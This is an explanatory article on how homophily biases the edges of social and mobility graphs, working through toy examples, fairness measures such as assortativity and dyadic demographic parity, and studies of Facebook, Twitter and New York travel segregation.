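# How Homophily Biases the Edges of a Graph and How That Bias Leads to Unfair Outcomes

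## Graphs, homophily and what makes an edge biased

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a graph of a school, the nodes might be pupils, with an edge between any two who are friends. In a graph of a city, the nodes might be neighbourhoods, with edges that record how many people travel from one to another. Social media sites use graphs to suggest new contacts, and epidemiologists use them to work out where an infection is likely to spread next.

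People befriend, marry and work with others who resemble them in race, age, religion or schooling more often than they would by chance, a tendency sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed research going back to the 1920s and found this pattern in relationships of every strength, from marriage to appearing together in public. Several of the traits involved, including race, gender, age and income, are sensitive attributes, meaning traits that nobody should use as a basis for treating people unequally.

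The worry is that homophily leads to unfair outcomes through a series of steps. Similar people form links, someone records those links or estimates them from other data, an algorithm uses the resulting graph, and one group fares worse than another. Each step is plausible on its own. It is harder to establish whether bias carries through all of them, because new bias can enter at any step and a group may fare worse for reasons that have little to do with homophily.

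### Ten people and sixteen edges

Suppose ten people, six in group A and four in group B, have 16 friendships among them. The density of edges is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges.

| Pairs | Possible pairs | Edges | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within A | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Within B | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Between A and B | 24 | 4 | 0.17 |
| All | 45 | 16 | 0.36 |

A computer usually stores such a graph as an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise. Friendship runs both ways, so each of the 16 edges appears twice and the matrix holds 32 ones. The homophily is visible when the six A members are listed first, because the block for pairs within A has 18 ones in its 30 off-diagonal cells, while each of the two blocks for pairs across groups has four ones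 in 24 cells. If an edge carries a weight, such as the number of messages two people exchange in a week, the weight replaces the 1.

Twelve of the 16 edges, or 75%, fall within a group. Judging whether that share is high requires a baseline. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 are within a group, so if edges were placed at random, about 47% of them would fall within a group. This kind of baseline is called a null model, and it gives the links one would expect if some chosen factor played no part.

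Even for ten people, more than one null model is reasonable. Members of A have 3.67 edges each on average and members of B have 2.5. If everyone kept their own number of edges but drew partners at random from the other nine people, the expected share of edges within groups would be 49%, because members of A have more edges each and also more fellow members to connect to. The Coleman index, a standard measure of segregation, uses this second kind of baseline. Here it differs from plain random mixing by only two percentage points, but the difference can be larger. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (Eminente, Omodei and Starnini, 2026) works out a case in which one group makes up 20% of the population and the true preference for one's own group is 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. An index built on plain random mixing gives 0.67.

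### Opportunity and preference

An excess of within-group edges can come from whom people are able to meet (opportunity) or from whom they choose among those they meet (preference). *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) gives the example of two professions. If most school teachers are women and most investment bankers are men, friendships made at work will mostly join people of the same gender, even if nobody considers gender when choosing among colleagues.

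The same can happen among the ten people. Suppose five of the A members work upstairs with one member of B, and the remaining A member works downstairs with the other three members of B. If people befriend only those on their own floor, 13 of the 21 possible pairs are within a group, so opportunity alone would put 62% of edges within groups. The observed share is 75%, and the remaining 13 percentage points may be due to preference or something else.

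How much homophily appears to come from choice depends on how finely an analyst describes people's opportunities to meet. McPherson and colleagues separate baseline homophily, which follows from the make-up of the pool of potential contacts, from inbreeding homophily, which is any homophily beyond that. They warn against reading the excess as choice, because it also includes the effects of workplaces and clubs, and of other attributes correlated with the one under study.

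Eminente and colleagues simulated an extreme case of that last effect in a school of 60 students, where 92% of the Black students and 16% of the White students were women. The students had no racial preference, but they preferred friends of their own gender so strongly that a same-gender pair was 24 times as likely to form a tie as a mixed-gender pair. Cross-race friendships made up 23% of all ties, against 49% expected by chance. An analyst who had recorded race but not gender would have found heavy racial segregation and wrongly attributed it to racial preference. Since the school's composition was extreme, the simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but not how much of the segregation in real schools it explains.

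In real classrooms, too, observed homophily depends partly on opportunity. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?*, a 2026 study of friendship and rejection among adolescents, found that observed homophily falls as the out-group's share of the class rises, for every attribute it examined. Much of this drop occurs because a larger out-group leaves students fewer classmates of their own group to name. The study corrects for this by measuring preference net of the opportunity structure.

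That remedy assumes that opportunities come from outside, but they often result from people's own choices. Someone may choose a university because it is full of people like themselves, and *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) raises the question of whether such a case should count as exposure or choice. Kossinets and Watts add that earlier constraints limit such choices and earlier acquaintances shape them. They followed the e-mail of 30,396 members of an American university over an academic year and found that new ties formed overwhelmingly between people who already shared a contact or an activity. Similar people were more likely to share one to begin with. In their account, a modest preference can produce striking homophily when it acts repeatedly on a pool that earlier preferences have already narrowed. So any clean split of the ten people's 75% into opportunity and preference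 depends on which point in time we start from.

### Assortativity

A single score for the whole graph is convenient, and the most common one is the assortativity coefficient, which the physicist Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks* (2003), defined as

r = (observed within-group share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

The expected share here is calculated from the ends of edges. Sixteen edges have 32 ends, and 22 of them (69%) belong to members of A and 10 (31%) to members of B. If ends joined at random, the share of edges within groups would be 0.69² + 0.31², or about 57%. For the ten people, r is (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.42. A value of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means that no edge crosses between groups. Negative values mean that people link across groups more than they would by chance. The lowest possible value can be above −1. It is −0.33 for four groups with equal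 shares of the ends, because random mixing among that many groups already pairs mostly unlike people.

Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, a tutorial that lists 16 measures for ordinary graphs, describe the assortativity score r as severely distorted when groups differ in size and unable to capture groups that mix in different ways. Among the ten people, 82% of the edge ends of A members lead to other A members and 60% of those of B members lead to other B members, but r combines the two into one number. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five graphs with quite different local patterns, although each has 40 nodes, 160 edges and an overall assortativity of exactly 0. The odds ratio, an alternative on the tutorial's list, does not depend on group sizes. It compares the odds of an edge within groups (12 to 9) with the odds between them (4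 to 20), which gives 6.7 for the ten people.

### Dyadic demographic parity

Assortativity describes a pattern, but calling an edge biased requires a standard to judge that pattern against. In this literature, edge bias means that the presence or weight of edges depends on the sensitive attributes of the nodes they join. The matching standard is dyadic demographic parity, which applies to pairs of nodes and requires an edge to be equally likely whichever groups the two nodes belong to.

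Navarro, Rey and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Subpopulation Bias for Fair Network Topology Inference*, measure the departure from this standard with a group-wise gap. For each group, take the density of edges within it, subtract the density of edges between it and the other group, and ignore the sign. Then add up the results. Group A contributes 0.60 − 0.17 = 0.43 and group B contributes 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33, so the gap is 0.77 before rounding of the parts. With three or more groups the sum runs over every ordered pair of groups. Navarro, Buciulea and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data*, later squared the differences and averaged them, which turns the same ten people's 0.77 into 0.15. Figures from the two papers are not comparable. (There is also a stricter, node-wise gap, which checks the balance of each person's own edges.)

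Many authors use a weaker condition that pools all within-group pairs and compares their density with that of all between-group pairs. Pooling can hide differences between the groups. If the ten people instead had seven edges within A, none within B and eight between the groups, the density would be 7/21 for within-group pairs and 8/24 for between-group pairs. Both equal one third, so the weaker condition holds, even though no member of B has a friend in B and the group-wise gap is 0.47. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) makes this objection to the way researchers evaluate link prediction, the task of scoring unlinked pairs by how likely they are to be linked. A model could favour links between men over links between women and still pass the pooled test.

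A graph can satisfy parity for the presence of edges but not for their weight. This happens if edges are equally common within and between groups, but friends within A exchange ten messages a week and friends across groups exchange two. Navarro and colleagues use a definition that covers weights, whereas much earlier work considers only whether an edge exists.

Parity also concerns probabilities, while the gap is calculated from the edges in one particular graph. With only ten people, the gap could be well above zero by chance alone. Group B has only six possible pairs, so adding or removing one friendship changes its density by 0.17. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that audits should use statistical tests instead of comparing one such figure with a fixed threshold, which raises false alarms for small groups.

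### Where new bias can enter

A graph can first acquire a bias that the friendships lack when its edges are recorded. Kossinets and Watts took their messages from the university's central mail server and had to leave out accounts run by individual departments, whose users were mostly faculty and graduate students in fields such as computer science, mathematics and physics. If the gender balance in those fields differs from that in the rest of the university, the chance that a real contact is missing from the graph depends on gender. Recording errors can also understate homophily. McPherson and colleagues report that people who are asked whether they have a friend of another race search their memories harder for one, so surveys that ask this question count too many cross-race ties relative to same-race ties.

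Analysts often infer edges from data about the nodes, such as votes, prices or movements, rather than observing them directly. Some groups may supply less data than others, or noisier data. Navarro and colleagues (2025) note that a graph estimated from unfair data can lead to discriminatory outcomes even if the true graph has no bias. A graph with no preference for linking particular groups may also connect some people so poorly that help or information never reaches them. An unequal outcome by itself is therefore weak evidence of homophily.

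The algorithm on a site that recommends contacts produces a ranked list, and most users look only at the top. Mattos and colleagues point out that demographic parity does not depend on the order of the list. A list can contain the right proportions of within-group and between-group pairs and still rank all the within-group pairs first.

An algorithm inherits bias when its output is as biased as its input on the same measure, and amplifies bias when its output is more biased. Suppose a member of A, picked at random, hears of a vacancy and tells all their friends. Each other member of A then has a 0.60 chance of hearing about it, and each member of B has a 0.17 chance. The rule "tell your friends" doesn't refer to groups, but it inherits the bias in the graph because the difference between these chances, 0.43, is the same as the difference in edge density.

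Whether a recommender appears to inherit bias or amplify it can depend on the measure. Suppose a recommender proposes eight new friendships, four within A, two within B and two between the groups, and everyone accepts. The within-group share of all edges stays at 75%, which suggests that the recommender only inherited the bias. The group-wise gap, however, rises from 0.77 to 1.20, which suggests amplification, though most of that rise comes from the graph having 50% more edges. Navarro and colleagues divide the gap by the overall density in their experiments. In this example, that version rises only slightly, from 2.16 to 2.25. Studies that report amplification therefore need to be read with their choice of measure in mind.

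### Fairness of outcomes

Two further standards apply to the outcomes people receive. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires that a favourable decision be equally common in every group. The vacancy example fails it by 0.43. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity, which requires that people who merit the favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, have the same chance of receiving it whatever their group.

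A decision can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose an agency offers places on a training scheme to the ten people, and three members of A and all four members of B are suited to it. With five places, it admits the three suited members of A and two members of B. Half of each group gets in, so statistical parity holds. But every suited member of A gets a place and only half the suited members of B do, so equal opportunity fails. If the agency instead has seven places and admits exactly the seven suited people, equal opportunity holds but statistical parity fails, because it admits 50% of A and 100% of B.

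In cases of the second kind, statistical parity would forbid a decision rule that makes no mistakes, which Hardt and colleagues consider a serious flaw. Their objection is persuasive if suitability itself is fairly determined, but in a homophilous graph it may not be. If suitability requires some experience, and people get their first experience through friends, then the edges have already helped to decide who counts as suited, and equal opportunity takes the result as given. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind. They prove that situations can produce identical statistics even when they differ in how the attribute, the outcome and the prediction depend on one another. People might judge these situations differently, but no test based on those statistics alone can tell them apart.

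### Statistical bias and unfairness

So far, "bias" has been a statistical term meaning that edges depend on group membership. It does not imply that the edges are wrong or unfair. The 12 within-group friendships among the ten people may all be real, in which case removing some to reach parity would make an accurate graph inaccurate. The people may also value these friendships. *Stronger together?* (2024), a mathematical study of homophily, describes a trade-off in which ties within a group foster cohesion and a sense of belonging but can cut people off from opportunities outside it, which is a particular danger for minorities.

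Missing or invented edges make the record inaccurate. If it omits friendships in B more often than friendships in A, one can object to that inaccuracy without any theory of justice. When the edges are accurate, the objection has to concern how they are used, and it needs a premise from outside the graph. In the vacancy example, the premise might be that people have a claim to hear about jobs they could do, whoever their friends are. Few would say the same of an invitation to a birthday party, though it would spread along the same edges with the same gap of 0.43.

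The cause of the homophily also matters to the argument, although it does not settle it. If members of B know few members of A because the employer put them on different floors, they have a complaint against the employer. If the cause is preference, the argument that members of B must accept the results of their own choices assumes that the preference was theirs. They may instead have sought out members of A and met with little interest, and the adjacency matrix would be the same, with a density of 0.17 between the groups.

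Researchers disagree about what makes a graph's edges fair. Navarro and colleagues want edges to be balanced across groups. Mattos and colleagues want predicted links to keep the proportions of the original graph, with the two kinds of within-group pair counted separately. Of the eight recommendations above, 50% are within A, 25% are within B and 25% are between groups, compared with 56%, 19% and 25% of existing friendships. They are nearly fair in composition by the standard of Mattos and colleagues but plainly fail dyadic parity. The disagreement is over whether existing friendships should be the benchmark, which measuring the graph can't settle.

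## Observed networks of friendship and movement

The strength of homophily depends on the trait and on which ties researchers count. For close ties, McPherson and colleagues rely on Marsden's 1987 analysis of a national survey in which American adults named the people with whom they discussed important matters. Of those who named at least two people, only 8% named anyone of another race. Compared with confidants chosen at random from the population, theirs were less than a seventh as diverse in race, about half as diverse in education, about 60% as diverse in age and about 70% as diverse in sex.

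Including relatives tends to make a person's list less racially mixed, because most people marry within their race, but more mixed by sex and age, because a family usually contains both sexes and several generations. Among people who named no relatives, racial diversity was about a quarter of what random choice would give, well above the overall figure. Leaving out relatives lowered age diversity to less than half. A graph of family ties and a graph of friendships among the same people can therefore have different edge biases, so the choice of which ties to record determines which bias an algorithm receives.

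White Americans have the least racially mixed networks, largely because they are the biggest group and so have the most chances to meet one another. After subtracting the homophily that group size alone would produce, researchers find more among Black Americans than among White Americans. Jews are a more extreme case. They made up less than 2% of the US population, but 80% of their marriages were to other Jews. Marsden's survey does not show whether members of small groups spend their time in more segregated settings, which would be a matter of opportunity, or go out of their way to keep ties with one another, which would be a matter of preference.

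### Ties on Facebook and Twitter

Most of a person's ties are much weaker than those to confidants, and online networks record many of these weaker ties. *Sources of Segregation in Social Networks* (2017), by Hofstra, Corten, van Tubergen and Ellison, examined ethnic and gender segregation among the more than one million Facebook friends of 2,800 Dutch adolescents, an average of over 350 each. Adolescents who had many chances to befriend people like themselves, as those in the ethnic majority did, had highly segregated networks. Those in segregated schools, neighbourhoods and associations also tended to have segregated Facebook networks. Hofstra's short summary of the study, *Segregation in Social Networks on Facebook*, explains that people usually add someone on Facebook after meeting them offline, so the site reproduces the segregation of the places where they met.

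That account is convincing for teenagers who add their classmates, but it does not explain how the schools became segregated, which may have involved parents' preferences. It also fits Twitter less well, because users can easily follow strangers.

In *Homophily, group size, and the diffusion of political information in social networks*, Halberstam and Knight (2016) traced about 90 million links among 2.2 million Twitter users who followed at least one candidate for the US House of Representatives around the 2012 election. They classed users as conservative if they followed more Republican than Democratic candidates, and as liberal if they followed more Democratic ones. Homophily was about as strong as other researchers had found in offline high-school friendship networks.

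Halberstam and Knight also collected nearly 500,000 retweets of candidates' messages, which let them check whether homophily in the links affected what reached people. They counted a user as exposed to a tweet if someone the user followed had retweeted it, whether or not the user read it. Members of the larger political group had more connections, were exposed to more tweets per person and were exposed to them sooner. Tweets from either side disproportionately reached users who shared its politics, and reached them faster. This pattern was stronger for candidates' political tweets than for their other tweets.

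The sample covers only people engaged enough to follow a candidate. Among these users, Halberstam and Knight found much less political segregation in which news outlets they followed than in their links to one another. Homophily measured on one kind of edge may therefore be a poor guide to homophily on another, even on the same site.

### Why a snapshot cannot explain homophily

All the studies so far describe a network at roughly one point in time. In the earlier example of ten people with 16 friendships, suppose that the six members of A smoke and the four members of B do not. The smokers may have chosen one another as friends, they may have met in the only place where smoking is allowed, or they may have started smoking because their friends did (social influence). If a non-smoker with two friends in A and one in B starts smoking, the number of friendships within groups rises from 12 to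 13, although nobody has gained or lost a friend. Choice of friends, a shared meeting place and social influence could each produce the same adjacency matrix.

Influence cannot change someone's age or race, so it matters mainly for habits, opinions and other traits that people can acquire. McPherson and colleagues report that people tend to assume their friends agree with them and to avoid topics on which they disagree. Surveys that ask people to describe their friends' opinions may therefore overstate how similar friends are.

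Longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time, can show whether friends were already similar before they became friends. If two pupils both smoked before they met, their friendship cannot have started the habit. According to McPherson and colleagues, Cohen (1977) and Kandel (1978) analysed such data and found that friends resembled one another in school achievement and marijuana use more because similar pupils became friends than because friends influenced each other. Friendships between dissimilar pupils were also slightly more likely to end. Before these studies, researchers had long treated similarity among teenage friends as evidence of peer pressure.

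However, knowing the order of events is not enough to separate opportunity from preference. In a study covered by the same review, Shrum and colleagues (1988) found that third-graders had about two thirds as many cross-race friendships as expected by chance, while middle-school pupils had only 10% as many. Children may become less willing to befriend classmates of another race as they grow up. But schools also sort pupils into classes by achievement, which reduces contact between racial groups where achievement differs by race. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a record of whom each pupil could have befriended.

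Data on whole networks come closer to such a record, because they include the people someone did not choose. Minozzi, Song and colleagues (2019) followed whole networks at several sites and recorded many kinds of relationship. They tested whether people seek out knowledgeable and like-minded partners for political discussion or mostly talk politics with people they know for other reasons. The second process shaped the discussion networks much more. This agrees with the university e-mail study by Kossinets and Watts. In both studies, preferences may already have shaped the earlier ties.

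On a social media site, homophily can come from the users, who decide whom to connect with, or from the platform, which decides what to show them. A sudden change to the platform offers another way to separate these causes. The economist Shaw studied a Facebook update that increased homophily, using Meta's data on how Americans engaged with news articles from 2017 to 2019. Because users did not choose the update, a shift that coincides with it is hard to attribute to a change in their preferences.

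In *Socializing Alone*, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2026) used a dispute between Facebook and Google over sharing user data during Facebook's early expansion. The dispute left lasting differences in online homophily between US counties. Using these differences, they conclude that online homophily has undermined social cohesion. Their design is meant to measure the effects of homophily and provides little evidence about why people prefer similar contacts. It also requires that the dispute affected local life only through online homophily. If the dispute also changed how many people in a county joined Facebook, for example, the estimate would mix the two effects.

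### A network of movement in New York

People also encounter strangers in shops, offices and trains, and researchers can study these encounters across a city using phone location data. In *Deconstructing Mobility Segregation*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a graph of travel between places in New York City, called a mobility network, from data that the company SafeGraph collected between January 2019 and April 2021.

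The nodes are census tracts, the small areas for which the US Census Bureau publishes statistics. Nie and colleagues labelled each tract by the racial or ethnic group that made up at least half of its residents. They dropped tracts with no majority group or fewer than 100 residents, which left 1,569 of the city's 2,327 tracts. Of these, 631 were majority-White, 403 majority-Black, 394 majority-Hispanic and 141 majority-Asian. An edge runs from the tract where visitors live to the tract they visit, and its weight is the number of visitors in a month. The data leave out movement within the home tract.

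Nie and colleagues then added up the edges by group to form a mixing matrix, which shows how visits from each type of tract divide among the four types of destination. These are the shares for February 2020, the last month before the lockdown.

| Visitors from | To White tracts | To Black tracts | To Hispanic tracts | To Asian tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White tracts | 84% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Black tracts | 26% | 58% | 13% | 3% |
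| Hispanic tracts | 25% | 8% | 63% | 4% |
| Asian tracts | 37% | 5% | 9% | 49% |

Across all four groups, 69.27% of visits went to a tract with the same label as the visitor's own. If origins and destinations had been paired at random, with each group sending and receiving as many visits as it actually did, the share would have been about 32%. The assortativity coefficient for the month is therefore (0.693 − 0.316) / (1 − 0.316) = 0.55. Its average over the 14 months before the pandemic was 0.538, and it hardly varied from month to month.

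Nie and colleagues also report averages for the E-I index (0.369), the Gupta–Anderson–May index (0.504) and the diagonality index (0.498), but these add less support than their agreement suggests. The E-I index is the share of visits within groups minus the share between them. As Saxena and colleagues point out, it ignores group sizes, so a score of 0 does not mean random mixing, which in New York would give about −0.37. The Gupta–Anderson–May index gives every group the same weight, which Saxena and colleagues consider misleading when groups differ in size. The diagonality index is a correlation calculated after numbering the groups from one to four. Since racial groups have no natural order, numbering them differently could change the result.

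### How much distance explains

People mostly travel short distances, and New Yorkers of the same group tend to live near one another. Many visits would therefore stay within groups even if people ignored race. Nie and colleagues compared the observed visits with two null models to separate this effect from what they call active homophily.

The simpler model uses only demographics and assumes that visitors from every tract spread themselves across the four types of destination in proportion to the number of tracts of each type. White tracts make up 40% of the total, so they should receive 40% of the visits from each group. In February 2020 they received 84% of the visits from White tracts, 44 percentage points more than predicted. Their share of visits from the other three groups was, on average, 11 points lower than predicted. Nie and colleagues add the two figures to get a segregation index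 of 0.55 for White tracts, and average the four groups' indices to get one for the city.

This averaging cancels out the demographic correction, a consequence the paper does not discuss. The shares in each row add up to 100% in both the real city and the null model, so every excess within a group has an equal shortfall elsewhere in the row. If D is the sum of the four within-group excesses, the shortfalls also add up to D, and the citywide index is D/4 + D/12, or D/3. The null model's four within-group shares add up to 1 whatever the number of tracts in each group, so D is the sum of the four observed within-group shares minus 1. The citywide index is therefore the same as the Gupta–Anderson–May index, which is why both have an average of 0.504.

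The second null model adds distance. It is a gravity model, named after its resemblance to Newton's law:

expected visitors from i to j = λ × (visitors leaving i)^α × (visitors arriving at j)^β / (distance from i to j)^δ

Nie and colleagues fitted the four constants to the data. For the winter of 2019–20, δ was about 1.2, so doubling the distance between two tracts cuts the expected number of visitors by more than half. They then used the fitted model to generate 100 artificial networks, in which each tract sends out as many visitors as it did in the data, and used their average as the new baseline. The table shows the mean indices for the 14 months before the pandemic.

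| Tracts | Demographics only | Demographics and distance | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.537 | 0.191 | 36% |
| Black | 0.516 | 0.177 | 34% |
| Hispanic | 0.526 | 0.113 | 21% |
| Asian | 0.443 | 0.240 | 54% |
| City | 0.504 | 0.180 | 36% |

The same arithmetic gives the artificial city a score of 0.324, the difference between the two citywide figures. Its residents live where New Yorkers live and avoid long trips, but they disregard race. Where people live and how far they travel therefore account for nearly two thirds of the measured segregation.

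The correction also moves Asian tracts from the lowest index to the highest, while Hispanic tracts drop to the bottom. Nie and colleagues suggest that language and ethnic institutions draw visitors from one Asian neighbourhood to another, and that Hispanic segregation comes mainly from residential clustering. Their data contain no information on language or the purpose of trips, so this is a hypothesis. The size of the drop for Hispanic tracts is also uncertain, because the paper gives their excess of within-group visits in February 2020 as 0.034 in one place and 0.085 in another.

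### The 2020 lockdown

New York's stay-at-home order took effect on March 22, 2020. The number of visitors between tracts fell from an average of 24.4 million a month before the pandemic to 11.3 million in April. The remaining visits were more segregated, and the share of visits within groups rose from 69% in February to 72% in May. At its peak in April, the citywide index was about 10% above its earlier average based on demographics alone and about 23% above it after accounting for distance. In absolute terms, the increases were roughly 0.05 and 0.04, so most of the rise was in the part that distance does not explain.

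Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the restrictions affected "conscious travel decisions", but their matrices allow another reading. Between February and May, the share of visits that went to White tracts fell from 26% to 17% for residents of Black tracts, from 25% to 17% for residents of Hispanic tracts, from 37% to 29% for residents of Asian tracts and from 84% to 81% for residents of White tracts. If the lockdown had simply strengthened people's preference for their own group, the share for residents of White tracts should have risen. The closure of offices, shops and restaurants would explain a fall for all four groups if many of these places were in White tracts. White tracts make up 40% of all tracts but received 49% of all visits in February.

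Some of the change outlasted the strictest phase. By September 2020, the share of trips from White tracts that went to other White tracts had recovered to 97.5% of its earlier level, while the shares of trips from Black and Hispanic tracts that went to White tracts were still 20–25% below their earlier levels. Residents of Black and Hispanic tracts lost more access to White areas, and for longer, whatever the cause.

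### Does the remainder measure preference?

The value of 0.180, as a measure of active homophily, depends on which tracts are included. Nie and colleagues dropped mixed tracts, which removed almost a third of the city, including the neighbourhoods where contact between groups is probably most common. When their robustness check kept only tracts in which one group made up at least 70% of residents, the assortativity coefficient rose from 0.538 to 0.742 and the remainder after distance rose from 0.180 to 0.248. Including the mixed tracts would probably have lowered both figures.

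The labels also apply to whole tracts, which can hide homophily among the people who live in them. A tract that is 55% Black counts as Black, and so does every visitor who lives there. If its White residents make most of the trips to White tracts and its Black residents make most of the trips to Black tracts, the matrix understates the segregation between people. Visitors to a White tract also may not meet its White residents. In an office district, for example, they mostly meet other people who have travelled there.

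Distance is only one of the practical constraints on a trip. The model measures it in a straight line between the centres of two tracts, which ignores rivers and subway lines. Rents, prices and jobs also differ between neighbourhoods. If residents of two distant Black tracts used a hospital or discount store in each other's area because it was affordable, the model would count their trips as active homophily. The attribute that mattered would be missing from the data, as in the simulated school where gender preference looked like racial preference. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture detailed socioeconomic factors or distinguish avoidance of other groups from reliance on one's own. In their supplement they describe the remainder as an "upper bound" on the segregation that the capacity of destinations alone cannot explain.

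Errors in the distance correction can also resemble homophily. Tracts of the same group tend to be close together, so if the model predicts too few short trips, the trips it misses will mostly be within groups. A second analysis in the paper suggests that short trips do behave differently. Nie and colleagues added a term for racial similarity to the gravity model and estimated its strength. Two pairs of tracts that are equally far apart and equally busy illustrate the result. In one pair, both tracts are 80% White. In the other, one tract is 80% White and 10% Black, and the other is 80% Black and 10% White. When the model is fitted only to tracts more than a kilometre apart, it predicts about 3.5 times as many visitors between the similar tracts as between the dissimilar ones. The ratio is only 1.9 when shorter trips are included.

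Nie and colleagues prefer the estimate without short trips because they consider these mostly local errands that would obscure the choice of destination. But short trips make up about a quarter of all visits between tracts, so a measure of how segregated daily life is should include them. The single racial term also fits some groups better than others. For Hispanic tracts, adding race made the model less accurate in reproducing the share of visits going to White areas.

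The strength of this racial term also varies with the season. It was 2.26 in the winter before the pandemic, 2.90 from March to June 2020 and 2.01 from July to October 2020. Nie and colleagues find the last figure puzzling because their segregation indices were still high, and they attribute it to the uneven effects of local restrictions. However, the figure was 2.02 in the same months of 2019, so there was almost no year-on-year drop for the restrictions to explain.

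Most of these objections suggest that 0.180 overstates preference, but one suggests that the figure understates it. The null model treats the location of homes as given. If some people chose a neighbourhood for its racial make-up, their preference helped to create the clustering that the model attributes to distance and subtracts. The remainder therefore concerns only where people choose to go from their existing homes.

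### Income segregation in other cities

Hilman, García-Herranz and colleagues (2023), in *Mobility Segregation Dynamics and Residual Isolation During Pandemic Interventions*, studied segregation by income or poverty in Bogotá, Jakarta, London and New York. They had movement data for 995,000 phone users from January 2020 onwards and could infer home locations for 597,000. They divided neighbourhoods into ten socioeconomic classes and used a correlation to measure how closely the class of the places people visited matched that of their homes. A correlation is suitable because the classes have a natural order.

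Before the lockdowns, the correlation was 0.32 in Bogotá, 0.37 in Jakarta, 0.42 in London and 0.57 in New York. In London it rose to 0.61 during the first lockdown, fell to 0.47 when the city reopened and was 0.46 in the second lockdown. It also rose in Bogotá and Jakarta, but stayed fairly stable in New York as a whole, which Hilman and colleagues attribute to the imbalance between the city's boroughs. Even so, Nie and colleagues found a rise in racial segregation in New York, and there was no comparable citywide rise in segregation by income. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different phone data and Hilman and colleagues included the time people spent at home.

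In all four cities, people still made a larger share of their visits within their own class after reopening than before the pandemic, which Hilman and colleagues call residual isolation. The average difference was about 10 percentage points in New York, 20 in Bogotá and more than 30 in Jakarta. Without local visits, it was around zero. The lasting change was mainly that people stayed closer to home, where most residents belong to the same class. There is little sign that those who travelled farther became more selective about the class of the places they visited. Part of the change may also have been seasonal, because the baseline covers only the first weeks of 2020.

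Nilforoshan and colleagues (2023), in *Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities*, used phone data on 9.6 million Americans to estimate how often people of different economic status crossed paths. They found that segregation was 67% higher in the ten largest metropolitan areas than in those with fewer than 100,000 residents, and they attribute the difference to the greater choice of venues in large cities, many of which cater to a particular economic group. Segregation was lower where shopping centres and similar hubs lay between rich and poor neighbourhoods.

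That explanation makes opportunity and preference hard to separate. A small town may have one restaurant, which everyone uses, while a large city has cheap ones and expensive ones. Diners who choose by price end up among people with similar incomes, even if they don't care who else eats there. In the New York study, choosing by price would appear as active homophily wherever income and race are correlated.

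### People missing from phone data

All three studies of movement depend on people who carry a smartphone and use apps that share its location. The studies' methods then exclude some of these people. Hilman and colleagues defined a user's home as the place where the phone was most often found between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., and could not assign a home to 40% of their users. This rule may also assign night workers a home at their workplace, and these workers are unlikely to be spread evenly across income classes.

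Providers rarely publish the race or age of the people in their data, which makes it difficult to check who is missing. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston et al., 2021) gets around this by using North Carolina's voter records, which show the race and age of the people who voted at each polling place in the 2018 general election. Coston and colleagues compared these records with SafeGraph's data on visits to the same places and found that the phone data were less likely to capture older and non-white voters. The audit covers voters in one state on one day, so its figures cannot be assumed to hold for New York.

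An undercount of this kind would have only a small effect on the main result for New York. If the true number of visits from Black and Hispanic tracts were 20% higher than recorded, with the same mix of destinations, the share of all visits within groups would fall from 69.3% to 68.5%. The shares in each row of the mixing matrix would not change, because they do not depend on how many phones a group has. They would change if the missing residents of a tract travel differently from the recorded ones, as older people may well do, but the phone data cannot be used to estimate by how much.

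The undercount matters more when decisions depend directly on the number of visits. If a health department distributed supplies in proportion to recorded visits, places used mainly by older or non-white people would receive too little. Coston and colleagues warn of this risk for the groups most vulnerable to COVID-19.

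## Mathematical models of how homophily creates unequal positions

Phone records and surveys show only which links exist. With a mathematical model, a researcher can also study which links would form if people chose their contacts by a different rule. The researcher picks the rule, applies it equally to everyone and calculates each group's position. Position here mostly means degree, the number of edges a node has, because people with more contacts usually hear of more opportunities and are easier to find.

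### A calculation with two groups

Suppose a population has 80 majority and 20 minority members. Any two people from the same group become friends with probability 0.10, and any two from different groups with probability 0.02. A majority member has 79 potential friends in their own group and 20 outside it, so their expected degree is 79 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02 = 8.3. For a minority member it is 19 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.02 = 3.5. Majority members have more than twice as many friends on average, even though the same two probabilities apply to everyone.

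| Probability within groups | Probability between groups | Majority degree | Minority degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The gap equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference in group size, here 0.08 × 60 = 4.8. Homophily therefore produces a gap only when the groups differ in size, and a difference in size produces no gap when the two probabilities are equal. If people are more likely to connect with the other group than with their own, the minority comes out ahead, because its members have more people in the other group to connect with.

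This arithmetic assumes that people do not make up for missing contacts. If everyone kept making friends until they all had the same number, the gap in degree would disappear and the groups would differ only in who their friends were.

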